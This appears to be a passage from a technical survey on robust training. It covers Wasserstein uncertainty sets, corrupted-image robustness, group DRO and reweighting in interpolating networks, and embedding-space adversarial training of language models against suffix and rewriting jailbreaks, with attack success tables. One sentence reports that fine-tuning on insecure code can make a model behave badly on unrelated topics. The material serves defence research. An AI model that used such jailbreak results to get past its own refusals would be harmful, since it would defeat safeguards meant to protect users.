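Sharing the budget unevenly thus lowered these networks' accuracy by a further 12 and 14 percentage points. The attack achieved this only with a corrected loss, which is zero for images the network already misclassifies. With cross-entropy, the loss on those images can still rise, so the attack wastes budget on them. The true gap may be larger, since the uneven attack is a single 50-step method rather than a suite like AutoAttack.

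A limit on the average change across images may suit an attacker who can choose which images to alter heavily. It is less suitable if every altered image has to look unchanged to a person, because some images change by more than the usual per-image limit. Bai and colleagues propose ways to train against uneven attacks but do not test them, so their results show a weakness in existing networks but do not show that a different uncertainty set helps.

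They also use the gradient penalty to predict accuracy under attack. Let G be the first-order penalty per unit of radius, ℓ̄ the mean loss and W the mean loss on misclassified images. For a small radius r, the share of clean accuracy that survives is at least about

$$1-\frac{rG}{W-\bar\ell}$$

For a large network, this estimate and a matching upper bound took about half a second per 100 images, compared with 401 seconds for AutoAttack. They work well at a radius of 2/255. At 8/255, however, the supposed lower bound was higher than the measured value for some networks, so the linear approximation can fail at the radius most adversarial training uses.

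### Which natural changes fit inside the ball

A CIFAR image has 3,072 pixel values, counting its three colour channels. On a brightness scale of 0 to 1, adding 0.2 to every value is a change of 51/255 in the maximum norm, more than six times the usual limit. Its Euclidean length is 0.2 × √3,072, or about 11.1. For balls of Euclidean radius 0.5, this gives:

| Change to the dataset | ∞-Wasserstein | 2-Wasserstein | 1-Wasserstein |
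|---|---|---|---|
| Worst edit of length 0.5 to every image | inside | inside | inside |
| Noise with standard deviation 0.04 in every image | outside | outside | outside |
| Brightness up by 0.2 in every image | outside | outside | outside |
| Brightness up by 0.2 in one image in 500 | outside | inside | inside |
| Brightness up by 0.2 in one image in 25 | outside | outside | inside |

Wasserstein balls that limit the average change per image include large natural changes, but only to a small share of the images, whereas fog changes every image a camera takes.

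A small loss gradient can still protect a network against random noise much longer than the radius of the ball it was trained on. The noise in the table has a length of about 2.2 and a random direction, so its component along the loss gradient is typically only 0.04. To first order, it therefore changes the loss about as much as a worst-case edit of length 0.04, which is well inside the ball.

Brightness and contrast shifts are different because they change all the pixels in a coordinated way. If the gradient lines up with such a change, nearly its whole length contributes to the change in loss. Lower contrast also shrinks the pixel differences that distinguish one class from another, and a network that has learned to ignore small differences may stop detecting these first.

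### Adversarial training on corrupted images

Measurements broadly fit this account. *Robust NAS under adversarial training* (2024) compares many adversarially trained architectures on CIFAR-10-C, which applies 15 types of corruption to the CIFAR-10 test images, each at five levels of severity. At the highest severity, architectures with higher accuracy under attack also tend to have higher accuracy under every corruption except contrast. The networks are not robust to fog or contrast. All of them were trained adversarially, so these correlations do not show whether adversarial training beats ordinary training.

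*CTBENCH* (2024) does make that comparison, on corrupted MNIST digits. It also includes certified training, which minimises a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss within the norm ball. Each method helps with some corruptions and hurts with others. Adversarial training does better on digits with an added stripe, certified training does better on digits reduced to their edges, and both fail when the brightness changes.

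According to *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023), adversarial training on ImageNet improves accuracy on corrupted images only if the developer chooses the norm and radius carefully, and it often lowers accuracy on the original images. The paper suggests that different corruptions may resemble different norm balls. As a remedy, it proposes averaging the weights of networks trained with different norms, including one trained without adversarial training.

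*A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) is the broadest comparison and gives the least favourable evidence. It tests 55 ImageNet models against attacks, corruptions and shifted datasets, and finds a trade-off, for a given architecture, between robustness to attack and robustness to natural change. Pre-training on more data, or with a self-supervised objective that needs no labels, significantly improves natural robustness. This evidence suggests that a developer who expects new cameras and places but no attacker would do better to use compute for pre-training than for PGD.

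### The gradient penalty with and without augmentation

*DRO-Augment Framework* (Hu, Mukherjee and Paschalidis, 2025) separates the effect of the gradient penalty from that of adding new images. Its method, DRO-Augment, first alters the training images at random, as in ordinary data augmentation, and then penalises the size of the loss gradient at the altered images. It does not search for a worst perturbation.

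They trained an 18-layer residual network with and without each component. The corruption results are for CIFAR-100-C, which has 100 classes. The attack results are for PGD at 8/255 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images.

| Other components | CIFAR-100-C: without / with penalty | Fashion-MNIST under PGD: without / with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9 / 49.2% | 9.4 / 13.2% |
| Blending pairs of images | 52.6 / 54.1% | 18.4 / 23.2% |
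| Augmented images | 61.3 / 62.9% | 30.5 / 35.4% |
| Augmented images and a consistency loss | 63.9 / 65.1% | 36.3 / 44.6% |
| All of these | 67.1 / 67.6% | 17.9 / 21.8% |

The consistency loss penalises different predictions for different versions of the same image. On corrupted images, the penalty alone adds 1.4 points and augmentation alone adds 13.4. Together they add 15.0, so their effects are nearly additive. The penalty adds the least, half a point, when all the other components are present.

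The penalty helps more against attack, adding about 4 to 8 points, though augmentation again adds more. In the last row, the combination that does best under corruption does poorly under PGD, so one kind of robustness doesn't guarantee the other. The attack figures need some caution because, in a companion test on MNIST, the ordinary network scored 9.74% at each of the limits 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255. Identical scores near 10% suggest that it was giving every image the same label, which makes it a weak baseline.

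The network may partly explain the small gain under corruption. It uses ReLUs, which are poorly suited to a plain gradient penalty, and the paper's error bound applies to a smoother activation function.

Hu, Mukherjee and Paschalidis report the largest gains for noise and blur. The next table shows how much accuracy at the highest severity changes, in percentage points, when the penalty is added to each of three augmentation methods. Mixup blends pairs of images, AugMix combines operations such as shifts and contrast changes, and NoisyMix both blends images and adds noise.

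| Corruption | CIFAR-10-C: Mixup / AugMix / NoisyMix | CIFAR-100-C: Mixup / AugMix / NoisyMix |
|---|---|---|
| White noise | +12.4 / −0.1 / +0.8 | −1.7 / +3.8 / +3.1 |
| Defocus blur | +2.7 / +2.3 / +0.7 | +2.3 / +3.2 / 0.0 |
| Fog | −0.4 / −1.4 / +2.5 | +3.6 / −2.2 / −0.9 |
| Contrast | −4.0 / +1.5 / +3.9 | +3.6 / +2.6 / +0.8 |

Results are most consistent for defocus blur, while accuracy in fog falls in four of the six comparisons. With Mixup, the penalty helps with noise and hurts with contrast on CIFAR-10-C, but does the reverse on CIFAR-100-C, which the sensitivity argument does not predict. The paper does not report how much these figures vary across repeated runs, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

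### Sets built from a model of the change

If the ball leaves out the changes that matter, the developer can describe them directly. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, replaces the perturbed image x + δ with G(x, δ), where G is a function that changes, say, the weather in an image, and δ sets the kind and amount of change:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \ell\big(\theta,(G(x,\delta),y)\big)\Big]$$

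With G(x, δ) = x + δ and a norm limit on δ, this is ordinary adversarial training. A developer can write G down for rotation or background colour, but for snow or dusk, Robey learns it from two collections of images, such as street signs in sunshine and in snow. The collections need not show the same signs. An image-translation network learns to keep an image's content and vary the rest according to δ, which consists of just two numbers.

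The images that G can produce from one photograph form a thin curved surface in pixel space. It can stretch far beyond any norm ball of the usual radius, but it contains almost none of the ball's points. An uncertainty set built from a brightness model therefore includes a dataset in which every image is brighter, but not one with small worst-case perturbations.

Robey tested several ways to use G on photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). One trains on a single random variant of each image, another on five. A third draws ten variants and keeps the one with the highest loss, and a fourth looks for the worst δ by gradient ascent. All of them also train on the original images. The table gives accuracy after the shift:

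| Training → test images | ERM | PGD | One random variant | Five random variants | Worst of ten | Gradient search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers, low → high contrast | 35.2% | 32.9% | 60.2% | 62.1% | 58.1% | 40.7% |
| House numbers, bright → dark | 33.3% | 30.6% | 68.2% | 63.2% | 66.5% | 19.3% |
| Traffic signs, low → high contrast | 67.0% | 69.5% | 73.6% | 78.4% | 73.9% | 78.8% |
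| Traffic signs, dark → bright | 65.0% | 67.6% | 78.5% | 82.0% | 79.1% | 74.8% |

PGD training is slightly worse than ERM on the house numbers and slightly better on the traffic signs. It may do better with a different perturbation limit, because Robey used 0.3, which is nearly ten times the usual 8/255 if pixels run from 0 to 1.

Training on random variants of the images brings large gains, and choosing the worst of ten adds almost nothing. Gradient search is the best method on one task but does worse than ERM on another, a weakness Robey attributes to searching only near the starting point. So the benefit comes mainly from which images the set contains, and hardly at all from training on the worst of them. The successful approach is therefore closer to data augmentation with a good simulator than to DRO.

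The comparison also favours the learned sets because Robey learned G from images that already showed the shift, and neither ERM nor PGD training had access to those images. A developer without photographs of snow cannot learn this kind of G for snow.

The model can still work somewhat beyond the data it was learned from. Robey learned a model of background colour changes on MNIST and reused it on five other datasets of digits, letters and clothing, where it raised accuracy by between 5 and 40 points. In another experiment, the training images of traffic signs had only mild snow and similar conditions, and the test images had more severe versions. Training with the learned model improved accuracy by up to 15 points over the best alternative.

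## Group reweighting in networks that fit every training example

When a deep network fits all its training data, the variance penalty of a divergence ball vanishes because the losses are all close to zero and so differ little. Reweighted training then tends to produce nearly the same network as ordinary training, unless the developer prevents the perfect fit, changes the loss or retrains part of the network on new data.

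### When every loss is close to zero

If training continued until the network fitted all four examples from the derivation of the penalty almost perfectly, their losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 1.6 might each shrink by a factor of 1,000. The standard deviation would then fall from 0.636 to 0.000636, and the penalty at a chi-square radius of 0.04 would fall from 0.127 to 0.000127. Even at an unlimited radius, the adversary could not raise the expected loss above the largest of the four losses, 0.0016.

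Every loss shrank by the same factor, so the penalty is still a quarter of the mean loss and the adversary's weights are unchanged. But lowering the loss on some examples no longer requires raising it on others. A network that brings every loss to zero minimises the ordinary objective and every reweighted one, so the uncertainty set no longer determines which network is best.

With KL divergence at a fixed temperature, the weights become nearly equal. At a temperature of 0.5, the weight on the highest loss falls from 0.86 to 0.2506, barely above an equal share.

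Researchers call this state interpolation. It is common in overparameterised networks, which have more parameters than training examples.

### Group DRO

The clearest measurements come from group DRO, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, applied to large networks. The uncertainty set resembles Hu and colleagues' grouped ball but has no limit on how far the proportions may move, so it contains every mixture of the groups. The adversary does best by putting all the weight on the group with the highest average loss R_g, so training minimises

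$$\max_{g}\ R_g(\theta)$$

Switching abruptly to the worst group at every step can make training unstable, so the algorithm shifts the group weights gradually. With a step size ν, each update is

$$q_g\ \leftarrow\ \frac{q_g\,e^{\nu R_g}}{\sum_h q_h\,e^{\nu R_h}}$$

The algorithm then takes a gradient step on the weighted loss. In practice, it estimates each R_g from a small batch of examples, and it takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training.

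Suppose two groups start with equal weights and have constant losses of 2.0 and 0.5. With ν = 0.01, the weights after 100 steps are 0.82 and 0.18. If both losses were a thousand times smaller, the same shift would take 100,000 steps. The group weights therefore almost stop moving as the network approaches interpolation.

### Worst-group accuracy on three datasets

Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on three datasets with known shortcuts. For Waterbirds, they pasted birds from photographs onto new backgrounds, so that 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. The CelebA training set has 162,770 portraits, of which 1,387 show blond men. In MultiNLI, the model must decide whether the first sentence in a pair implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Contradictions often contain words such as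 "never", so a model can use these words as a shortcut.

They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 image network and BERT, an early pre-trained language model. The table gives accuracy for ERM and group DRO, with the worst group in the last two columns:

| Dataset and regularisation | Average, test: ERM / group DRO | Worst group, training: ERM / group DRO | Worst group, test: ERM / group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
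| Waterbirds, standard | 97.3 / 97.4% | 100.0 / 100.0% | 60.0 / 76.9% |
| Waterbirds, strong weight decay | 95.7 / 96.6% | 35.7 / 97.5% | 21.3 / 84.6% |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 93.8 / 93.2% | 7.1 / 74.2% | 6.7 / 86.0% |
| CelebA, standard | 94.8 / 94.7% | 99.9 / 100.0% | 41.1 / 41.1% |
| CelebA, strong weight decay | 95.8 / 93.5% | 40.4 / 93.4% | 37.8 / 86.7% |
| CelebA, early stopping | 94.6 / 91.8% | 14.2 / 85.1% | 25.0 / 88.3% |
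| MultiNLI, standard | 82.5 / 82.0% | 99.9 / 99.0% | 65.7 / 66.4% |
| MultiNLI, early stopping | 82.8 / 81.4% | 78.6 / 83.3% | 66.0 / 77.7% |

Under standard settings, ERM already classifies the worst training group almost perfectly, so group DRO has little left to correct. The network fits the rare training examples without learning to recognise new ones like them. Waterbirds is a partial exception, since group DRO raises worst-group test accuracy by 17 points there despite perfect training accuracy. That gain is far larger than the sampling error of about two points, although Sagawa and colleagues treat the two methods as equal in their discussion of this setting.

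Weight decay penalises the squared norm of the network's parameters. For the image networks, the strong penalty was 1,000 to 10,000 times the usual one, enough to prevent a perfect fit. Early stopping also prevents a perfect fit. Fitting one group better then means fitting another worse, and ERM fits the common groups at the expense of the rare ones.

The benefit looks larger than it is in the regularised rows, because the same settings also make ERM perform worse than usual. When Sagawa and colleagues tuned each method separately, ERM reached a worst-group accuracy of 63.7% on Waterbirds, 47.8% on CelebA and 66.4% on MultiNLI, while group DRO reached 91.4%, 88.9% and 77.7%. They also tried weighting examples by the inverse of their group's size, a kind of simple remedy that Duchi and Namkoong did not test. These fixed weights achieved most of group DRO's gain over ERM on the two image datasets,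 with 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, but scored 64.8% on MultiNLI, below ERM.

Small groups also tend to lose more accuracy between training and test. With strong weight decay on Waterbirds, accuracy fell by 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Adding C/√n_g to each group's loss directs more weight to small groups, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant the developer tunes. This adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%.

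Group DRO can improve worst-group accuracy even when the training groups are not exactly right. In one CelebA test, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender label with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, which made 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy over the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when training used the correct groups and 37.8% for ERM.

### Why every weighting ends at the same solution

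Many different networks can fit the same training data perfectly. In a linear model with squared loss, reweighting does not affect which perfect fit training finds. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* for any method that minimises a weighted average of the losses, even if the weights change at every step. These methods include group DRO and training against a divergence ball.

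Let the model predict ⟨θ, x⟩, and let it have more features than training examples. Suppose also that the inputs are linearly independent, so that none is a weighted sum of the others. A gradient step with learning rate η is

$$\theta^{(t+1)}=\theta^{(t)}-\eta\sum_{i=1}^{n}q_i^{(t)}\big(\langle\theta^{(t)},x_i\rangle-y_i\big)\,x_i$$

The proof has three steps:

1. Every update is a sum of multiples of the training inputs. The weights change the multiples but cannot add a new direction, so θ⁽ᵗ⁾ − θ⁽⁰⁾ always stays in the span of the inputs, the set of all their weighted sums.
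2. Only one solution that training can reach in this way fits every example. If there were two, their difference v would lie in the span, and ⟨v, xᵢ⟩ = yᵢ − yᵢ = 0 for every i. Since v is itself a weighted sum of the inputs, ⟨v, v⟩ = 0, so v is zero. Linear independence guarantees that one such solution, θ\*, exists.
3. If the training loss goes to zero, then ⟨θ⁽ᵗ⁾ − θ\*, xᵢ⟩ goes to zero for every i. A vector in the span can have tiny products with all the inputs only if it is itself tiny, so θ⁽ᵗ⁾ converges to θ\*.

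For example, let the inputs be (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), with targets 1 and −1. Every solution of the form (1 − c, −1 − c, c) fits both examples. Training from zero always ends at (1, −1, 0), whether the examples are weighted 0.9 and 0.1 or the reverse. The other solutions differ from this one only along (−1, −1, 1), and training cannot move in that direction because both inputs are perpendicular to it.

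The argument depends on the training loss reaching zero. Zhai and colleagues prove that it does when the learning rate is small and each example's weight settles at a positive value. A chi-square adversary with a large radius can violate the second condition by giving some examples zero weight.

The final solution depends on the starting point and the training examples, so Zhai and colleagues recommend pre-training and additional data, which can change the solution where reweighting cannot. This agrees with the results on corrupted images, where new images helped more than the penalty did.

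### Wide networks and classification

A very wide network behaves almost like a linear model during training, because each parameter needs to move only slightly. The linear model's features are the gradients of the network's output with respect to its parameters at the start of training. Zhai and colleagues use this to extend the result to wide networks, again with squared loss. For a fully connected network of width D, the trained reweighted and ordinary models give predictions that differ by at most a constant times D^(−1/4) on any input of norm at most 1.

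The extension requires a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLUs, and output-layer weights that start at zero. The features of the training examples must be linearly independent, the learning rate must be small, and the example weights must again settle at positive values. Training must not stop early. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that such wide networks, whose features hardly change, may be poor models of real ones.

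Classification with the logistic loss needs a different argument, because the loss reaches zero only as the parameters grow without limit. What converges is their direction. For a linear model on data that it can separate perfectly, the limit is the max-margin classifier, the unit-length weight vector that makes the smallest margin as large as possible. This smallest margin does not depend on the example weights. For large margins m, the loss on an example with weight w is about

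$$w\,e^{-m}=e^{-(m-\log w)}$$

A weight of 100 therefore has the same effect as lowering the margin by 4.6, which matters when margins are around 5 but hardly at all when they are around 500.

Zhai and colleagues' theorem for wide classifiers covers only regularised training, because without regularisation the parameters grow and invalidate the linear approximation. If the regularised network's training loss is small enough, the network assigns inputs to the same class as the max-margin linearised network wherever the latter is sufficiently confident. *Neural Networks of Outcome Weighted Learning for Individualized Treatment Rules* (2026) describes a related result for overparameterised networks whose output quadruples when every parameter doubles, such as two-layer ReLU networks. In that result, positive weights on the training examples change the course of training but not the max-margin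 problem that its limit solves.

Experiments with deeper networks had already shown the same pattern. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) reports that, for most weight ratios between 256:1 and 1:256, the weights had a large effect early in training and almost none later. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a smaller study on CIFAR-10, reports the same pattern.

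### Six digits and the cost of regularisation

Zhai and colleagues checked the theory on six MNIST images, five zeros and a one, using a linear model with 784 parameters. With squared loss, ERM, fixed group weights and group DRO all reached zero training loss and converged to the same solution.

Convergence was much slower with the logistic loss. After 10 million passes through the data, the gap between the directions of the reweighted and ordinary models had stopped shrinking at about 0.06, because the loss had become too small for the computer to distinguish from zero. Slow convergence might also explain the 17-point gain on Waterbirds, where training lasted 300 passes.

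They then added a penalty of μ/2 times the squared distance from the starting parameters. At μ = 0.1, the training losses still went to zero and the three methods' solutions still agreed. At μ = 10, the losses stayed above zero and the solutions differed. The matching theorem for wide networks with squared loss shows that if the regularised model's training loss falls below ε, its predictions differ from those of unregularised ERM by at most a constant times √ε, plus an error that shrinks as the network widens.

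The two-example model behaves in the same way. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the solutions are:

| Penalty μ | Solution | Prediction for target 1 | Prediction for target −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −1, 0) | 1 | −1 |
| 0.001 | (0.996, −0.993, 0.003) | 0.999 | −0.990 |
| 0.1 | (0.75, −0.58, 0.17) | 0.92 | −0.42 |

Swapping the weights at μ = 0.1 changes the third coordinate from 0.17 to −0.17. The weights now matter only because the model no longer fits both examples.

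According to Zhai and colleagues, regularisation must significantly lower training accuracy for group reweighting to help, but raising the training loss may be enough. A model trained on Waterbirds with group DRO and strong weight decay still classified 99.1% of the training images correctly. However, when Sagawa and colleagues tried seven weight decay strengths from 0.01 to 10 for BERT on MultiNLI, none improved worst-group accuracy.

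### Early stopping

Weights affect how soon a network learns each distinction between classes, so stopping early can preserve their benefit. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on four MNIST digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. With ordinary training, the network could tell the two common digits apart by step 40, but the two rare ones only around step 183. With class weights, it had learned all the distinctions about equally well by step 70.

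They explain this with a simplified two-layer linear model. If common classes have R times as many examples as rare ones, ordinary training takes about √R times as long to tell the rare classes apart as it does the common ones. Weighting examples in inverse proportion to the square root of class frequency equalises these learning times. With or without the weights, the model eventually fits the labels perfectly and reaches the same final outputs.

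The developer has to know when to stop training. In their tuned comparison, Sagawa and colleagues chose the stopping point by worst-group accuracy on validation data. This requires validation data with group labels and enough examples from rare groups. Zhai and colleagues also cite benchmarks of real applications in which reweighting did not significantly beat ERM, even with early stopping.

### Losses with heavier tails

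A different loss can make the weights matter even when the model fits every training example. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) replaces the exponential tail of the logistic loss with one that falls in proportion to 1/m^α, where m is the margin. With α = 1, an example with weight w has loss w/m, so a weight of 100 has the same effect as dividing the margin by 100. Under the logistic loss, the same weight only shifts the margin by about 4.6, which becomes negligible as margins grow. In Zhai and colleagues' six-image test, the gap between the directions of the reweighted and ordinary models exceeded 0.22 and was still growing when training ended.

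The best weights are much larger than the ratio of class sizes. In very high dimensions, training inputs are nearly perpendicular, so each example's margin depends mainly on its own coefficient aᵢ in the solution. Minimising the sum of wᵢ/aᵢ while holding the sum of aᵢ² fixed makes aᵢ proportional to the cube root of wᵢ. If one class has ten times as many examples, the rare class needs a weight of 1,000 rather than 10 to have equal influence. For two high-dimensional clusters, Wang and colleagues prove that weights set by this cubic rule can bring the test error to zero as the data grow, while the max-margin classifier's error stays above one eighth if the imbalance is severe.

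Wang and colleagues tested the heavier-tailed loss on cats and dogs from CIFAR-10, with ten cats for each dog, and on a 2% sample of CelebA. All the networks fitted their training data perfectly. Reweighting had little effect with cross-entropy, and the heavier-tailed loss had higher test accuracy by up to 9 percentage points. Cubing the usual weights made them too large for stable training, so the researchers raised them to the power 1.5 on CIFAR-10 and 2 on CelebA. Early stopping improved results with both losses, which suggests that regularisation still helps when the loss has a heavier tail.

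### Retraining the last layer

Networks that rely on a shortcut often still learn the feature that the developer wants. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a network on Waterbirds by ERM and got a worst-group accuracy of 73.8%. With the same birds on a plain grey background, accuracy rose to 93.7%. Their remedy is to keep the network's features and train a new last layer on a small held-out dataset in which all groups are the same size. The table compares worst-group accuracy, including results on CivilComments, a set of online comments that the model must classify as toxic or not:

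| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |
| ERM with a new last layer | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |

The new last layer roughly matches group DRO and needs group labels only for the held-out validation data. The comparison slightly favours the new layer, because it is trained on that data, while group DRO uses the data only for tuning. The new layer also lowers average accuracy on Waterbirds from 98.1% to 94.2%.

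Reweighting can work in this setting too, because the last layer often has fewer parameters than there are held-out examples and cannot fit them all. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, calculate the weight that equalises the error of two classes, for squared loss and normally distributed features. If the rare class makes up a share π of the examples and δ is the number of features divided by the number of examples, the weight on the rare class should be

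$$\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}+\left(\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}-1\right)\frac{\delta}{2\pi-\delta},\qquad \delta<2\pi$$

With π = 0.2 and δ = 0.2, this gives 7, while the usual ratio of class sizes gives 4. When δ is 0.4 or more, no finite weight equalises the errors. Reweighting can therefore fail to balance the classes even when the model has too few parameters to fit every training example.

Last-layer features can also be inadequate. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) find in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* that networks sometimes discard important attributes before the last layer. Retraining on features selected from all layers improved worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks.

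### Language models and short fine-tuning runs

Short fine-tuning runs usually do not meet the theorems' conditions, because they stop before the training loss reaches zero. In Sagawa and colleagues' BERT experiments on MultiNLI, group DRO had fitted 99.3% of the training examples after 20 passes and was less than a point better than ERM on the worst test group. After three passes, the usual number for BERT, it had fitted 86.1% and was almost 12 points better. A pre-trained language model also differs from the randomly initialised, fully connected networks in the wide-network theorem. But a developer who makes many passes over a small set of refusal examples could reach interpolation, and could detect it from the spread of the training losses.

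Reinforcement learning is further from these conditions, because the model generates new answers throughout training instead of fitting a fixed set. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested group weights on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, in what it calls a toy study. After ordinary training, the model solved 33.9% of problems in the worst group at the first attempt. With basic group DRO, it solved 37.7%, but the weights became concentrated on about 12 groups. With a version that corrects for noisy estimates, it solved 39.6%, and about 24 groups stayed active.

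Weights can still have an effect in pre-training, because many continuations are plausible and the loss on new text therefore cannot fall to zero. *ESLM* (2025) trains on the tokens with the highest loss, which it interprets as a form of DRO, and reports better downstream performance than standard training. *Beyond Data Schedule* (2026) instead gives more weight to kinds of text with lower loss. On a mix of seven parts general knowledge to one part mathematics, its automatic weights were competitive with a good fixed ratio. The weights that help pre-training are therefore not always the ones a DRO adversary would choose. *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (2026) applied group DRO to a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, but it measured average accuracy across tasks, which does not show whether the worst group benefited.

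Reweighting cannot help if the dataset contains no examples that contradict the shortcut. For instance, fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can make it behave badly on unrelated topics. The method in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) identifies the unwanted factor from the parameter changes in an initial fine-tuning run, then restricts the gradients in a second run so that the model does not rely on that factor more than it already did.

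## Adversarial fine-tuning of language models in embedding space

Fine-tuning a language model on perturbed embeddings makes it much harder to jailbreak with suffix attacks, which add text to a harmful request. It protects less reliably against rewriting attacks, which rephrase the request. The theory of small balls explains little of this protection, because a small ball around a prompt's embeddings contains no other prompt.

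A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. Searching all combinations of tokens for the worst prompt is slow, but embeddings can change by arbitrarily small amounts, so PGD works on them much as it does on pixels. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) reports that R2D2, an earlier method that trains on actual text, needs 2,570 passes through the model to find one adversarial prompt, while finding one adversarial perturbation in embedding space takes 20.

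### The steps of CAT

Their method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), starts from a set of harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer and the refusal "Sorry, I can't do that." One training step works as follows:

1. The algorithm looks up the embeddings e of a harmful request and adds a perturbation δ to them. In ten small steps, it changes δ to make the harmful answer more likely. The perturbation of each token must stay within a Euclidean length of ε, which Xhonneux and colleagues set relative to the average length of the model's embeddings, at 0.05 for Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B.
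2. With the perturbation in place, it computes a loss that falls as the refusal becomes more likely and as the harmful answer becomes less likely.
3. It adds the usual loss on ordinary conversations, without any perturbation, and updates the model. Each batch contains seven ordinary examples for every harmful request.

The loss on one harmful request and one ordinary request is

$$-\tfrac12\log p_\theta(\text{refusal}\mid e+\delta)\;+\;\tfrac12\log p_\theta(\text{harmful answer}\mid e+\delta)\;-\;\log p_\theta(\text{ordinary answer}\mid\text{ordinary request})$$

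Without the last term, the model can minimise its loss by refusing everything. The middle term has no lower limit, because every halving of the harmful answer's probability lowers its logarithm by another 0.69, even when the probability is already negligible. In early experiments this term dominated training, and the models stopped answering harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore make the first two terms almost flat once they fall below a threshold.

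This loss weights all harmful requests equally, although a developer can add KL reweighting, as Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026) do in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*.

### The first-order penalty

For small ε, adversarial training amounts to penalising the loss gradient. Each token's perturbation has its own limit, so the dual norm used to measure this gradient is the sum of the Euclidean norms of the per-token gradients. CAT does not apply exactly this penalty, because its attack increases the probability of the harmful answer and ignores that of the refusal.

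Let aᵢ be the gradient of the harmful answer's log probability with respect to the i-th embedding, and bᵢ the same gradient for the refusal. The attack moves each embedding a distance ε along aᵢ. Leaving out the weights of one half, the loss on the harmful request rises by about

$$\varepsilon\sum_i\left(\|a_i\|-\frac{\langle a_i,b_i\rangle}{\|a_i\|}\right)\qquad\text{instead of}\qquad\varepsilon\sum_i\|a_i-b_i\|$$

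For a single token with a = (3, 0) and b = (0, −4), CAT's perturbation raises the loss by 3ε, while the worst perturbation would raise it by 5ε. CAT leaves out the second direction, which makes the refusal less likely without making the harmful answer more likely. Xhonneux and colleagues mention attacking the refusal itself as a possible extension.

The penalty also applies only to harmful requests, because training does not perturb ordinary ones. It therefore does not make the model less sensitive to its input in general.

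### CAPO and latent adversarial training

Xhonneux and colleagues also propose a variant based on preference learning, continuous adversarial preference optimisation (CAPO), which needs no ordinary conversations. It compares the model with a frozen copy of itself from before training, whose probabilities are p₀:

$$\left(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2,\qquad h=\log\frac{p_\theta(\text{refusal}\mid e+\delta)}{p_0(\text{refusal}\mid e)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(\text{harmful answer}\mid e+\delta)}{p_0(\text{harmful answer}\mid e)}$$

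With β = 0.25, the target for h is 2. This means that the trained model's odds of giving the refusal rather than the harmful answer under attack should be about 7.4 times the original model's odds without an attack. The loss rises again above that target, so training gives no incentive to make refusals ever more likely. Phi-3-mini trained with CAPO resisted all 40 test requests under each of three attacks and answered 90% of a set of simple harmless questions, compared with 65% when trained with CAT. A fourth attack succeeded against the CAPO model on 17.5% of requests.

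Latent adversarial training perturbs the activations inside the network instead of the embeddings. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) perturb four layers at once, limiting the Euclidean size of the perturbation separately at each layer. They reason that hidden activations represent more abstract features than inputs do, so training against attacks there may do more to remove the internal mechanisms behind harmful behaviour. After ordinary refusal training on Llama-3-8B, a rewriting attack succeeded 14.3% of the time and a suffix attack 3.9%. Adding perturbations to both the embeddings and the deeper layers reduced these rates to 3.3% and 0.9%.

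### Protection against real prompts

The perturbed embeddings in training generally match no actual token, so any protection against real jailbreaks has to carry over from one kind of input to another. Xhonneux and colleagues tested this on 40 harmful requests. *MixAT* (2025), which proposes a successor to CAT, retrained several models with the public code and tested them on a similar set of 40. The table gives attack success rates before and after CAT, and the share of harmless requests that the model still answered:

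| Test | Model | Suffix attack: before / after | Rewriting attack: before / after | Harmless requests answered: before / after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xhonneux and colleagues | Gemma-2B | 70.0 / 5.0% | 27.5 / 15.0% | 100 / 100% |
| | Phi-3-mini | 25.0 / 5.0% | 40.0 / 40.0% | 97.5 / 65.0% |
| | Mistral-7B | 87.5 / 17.5% | 90.0 / 77.5% | 100 / 100% |
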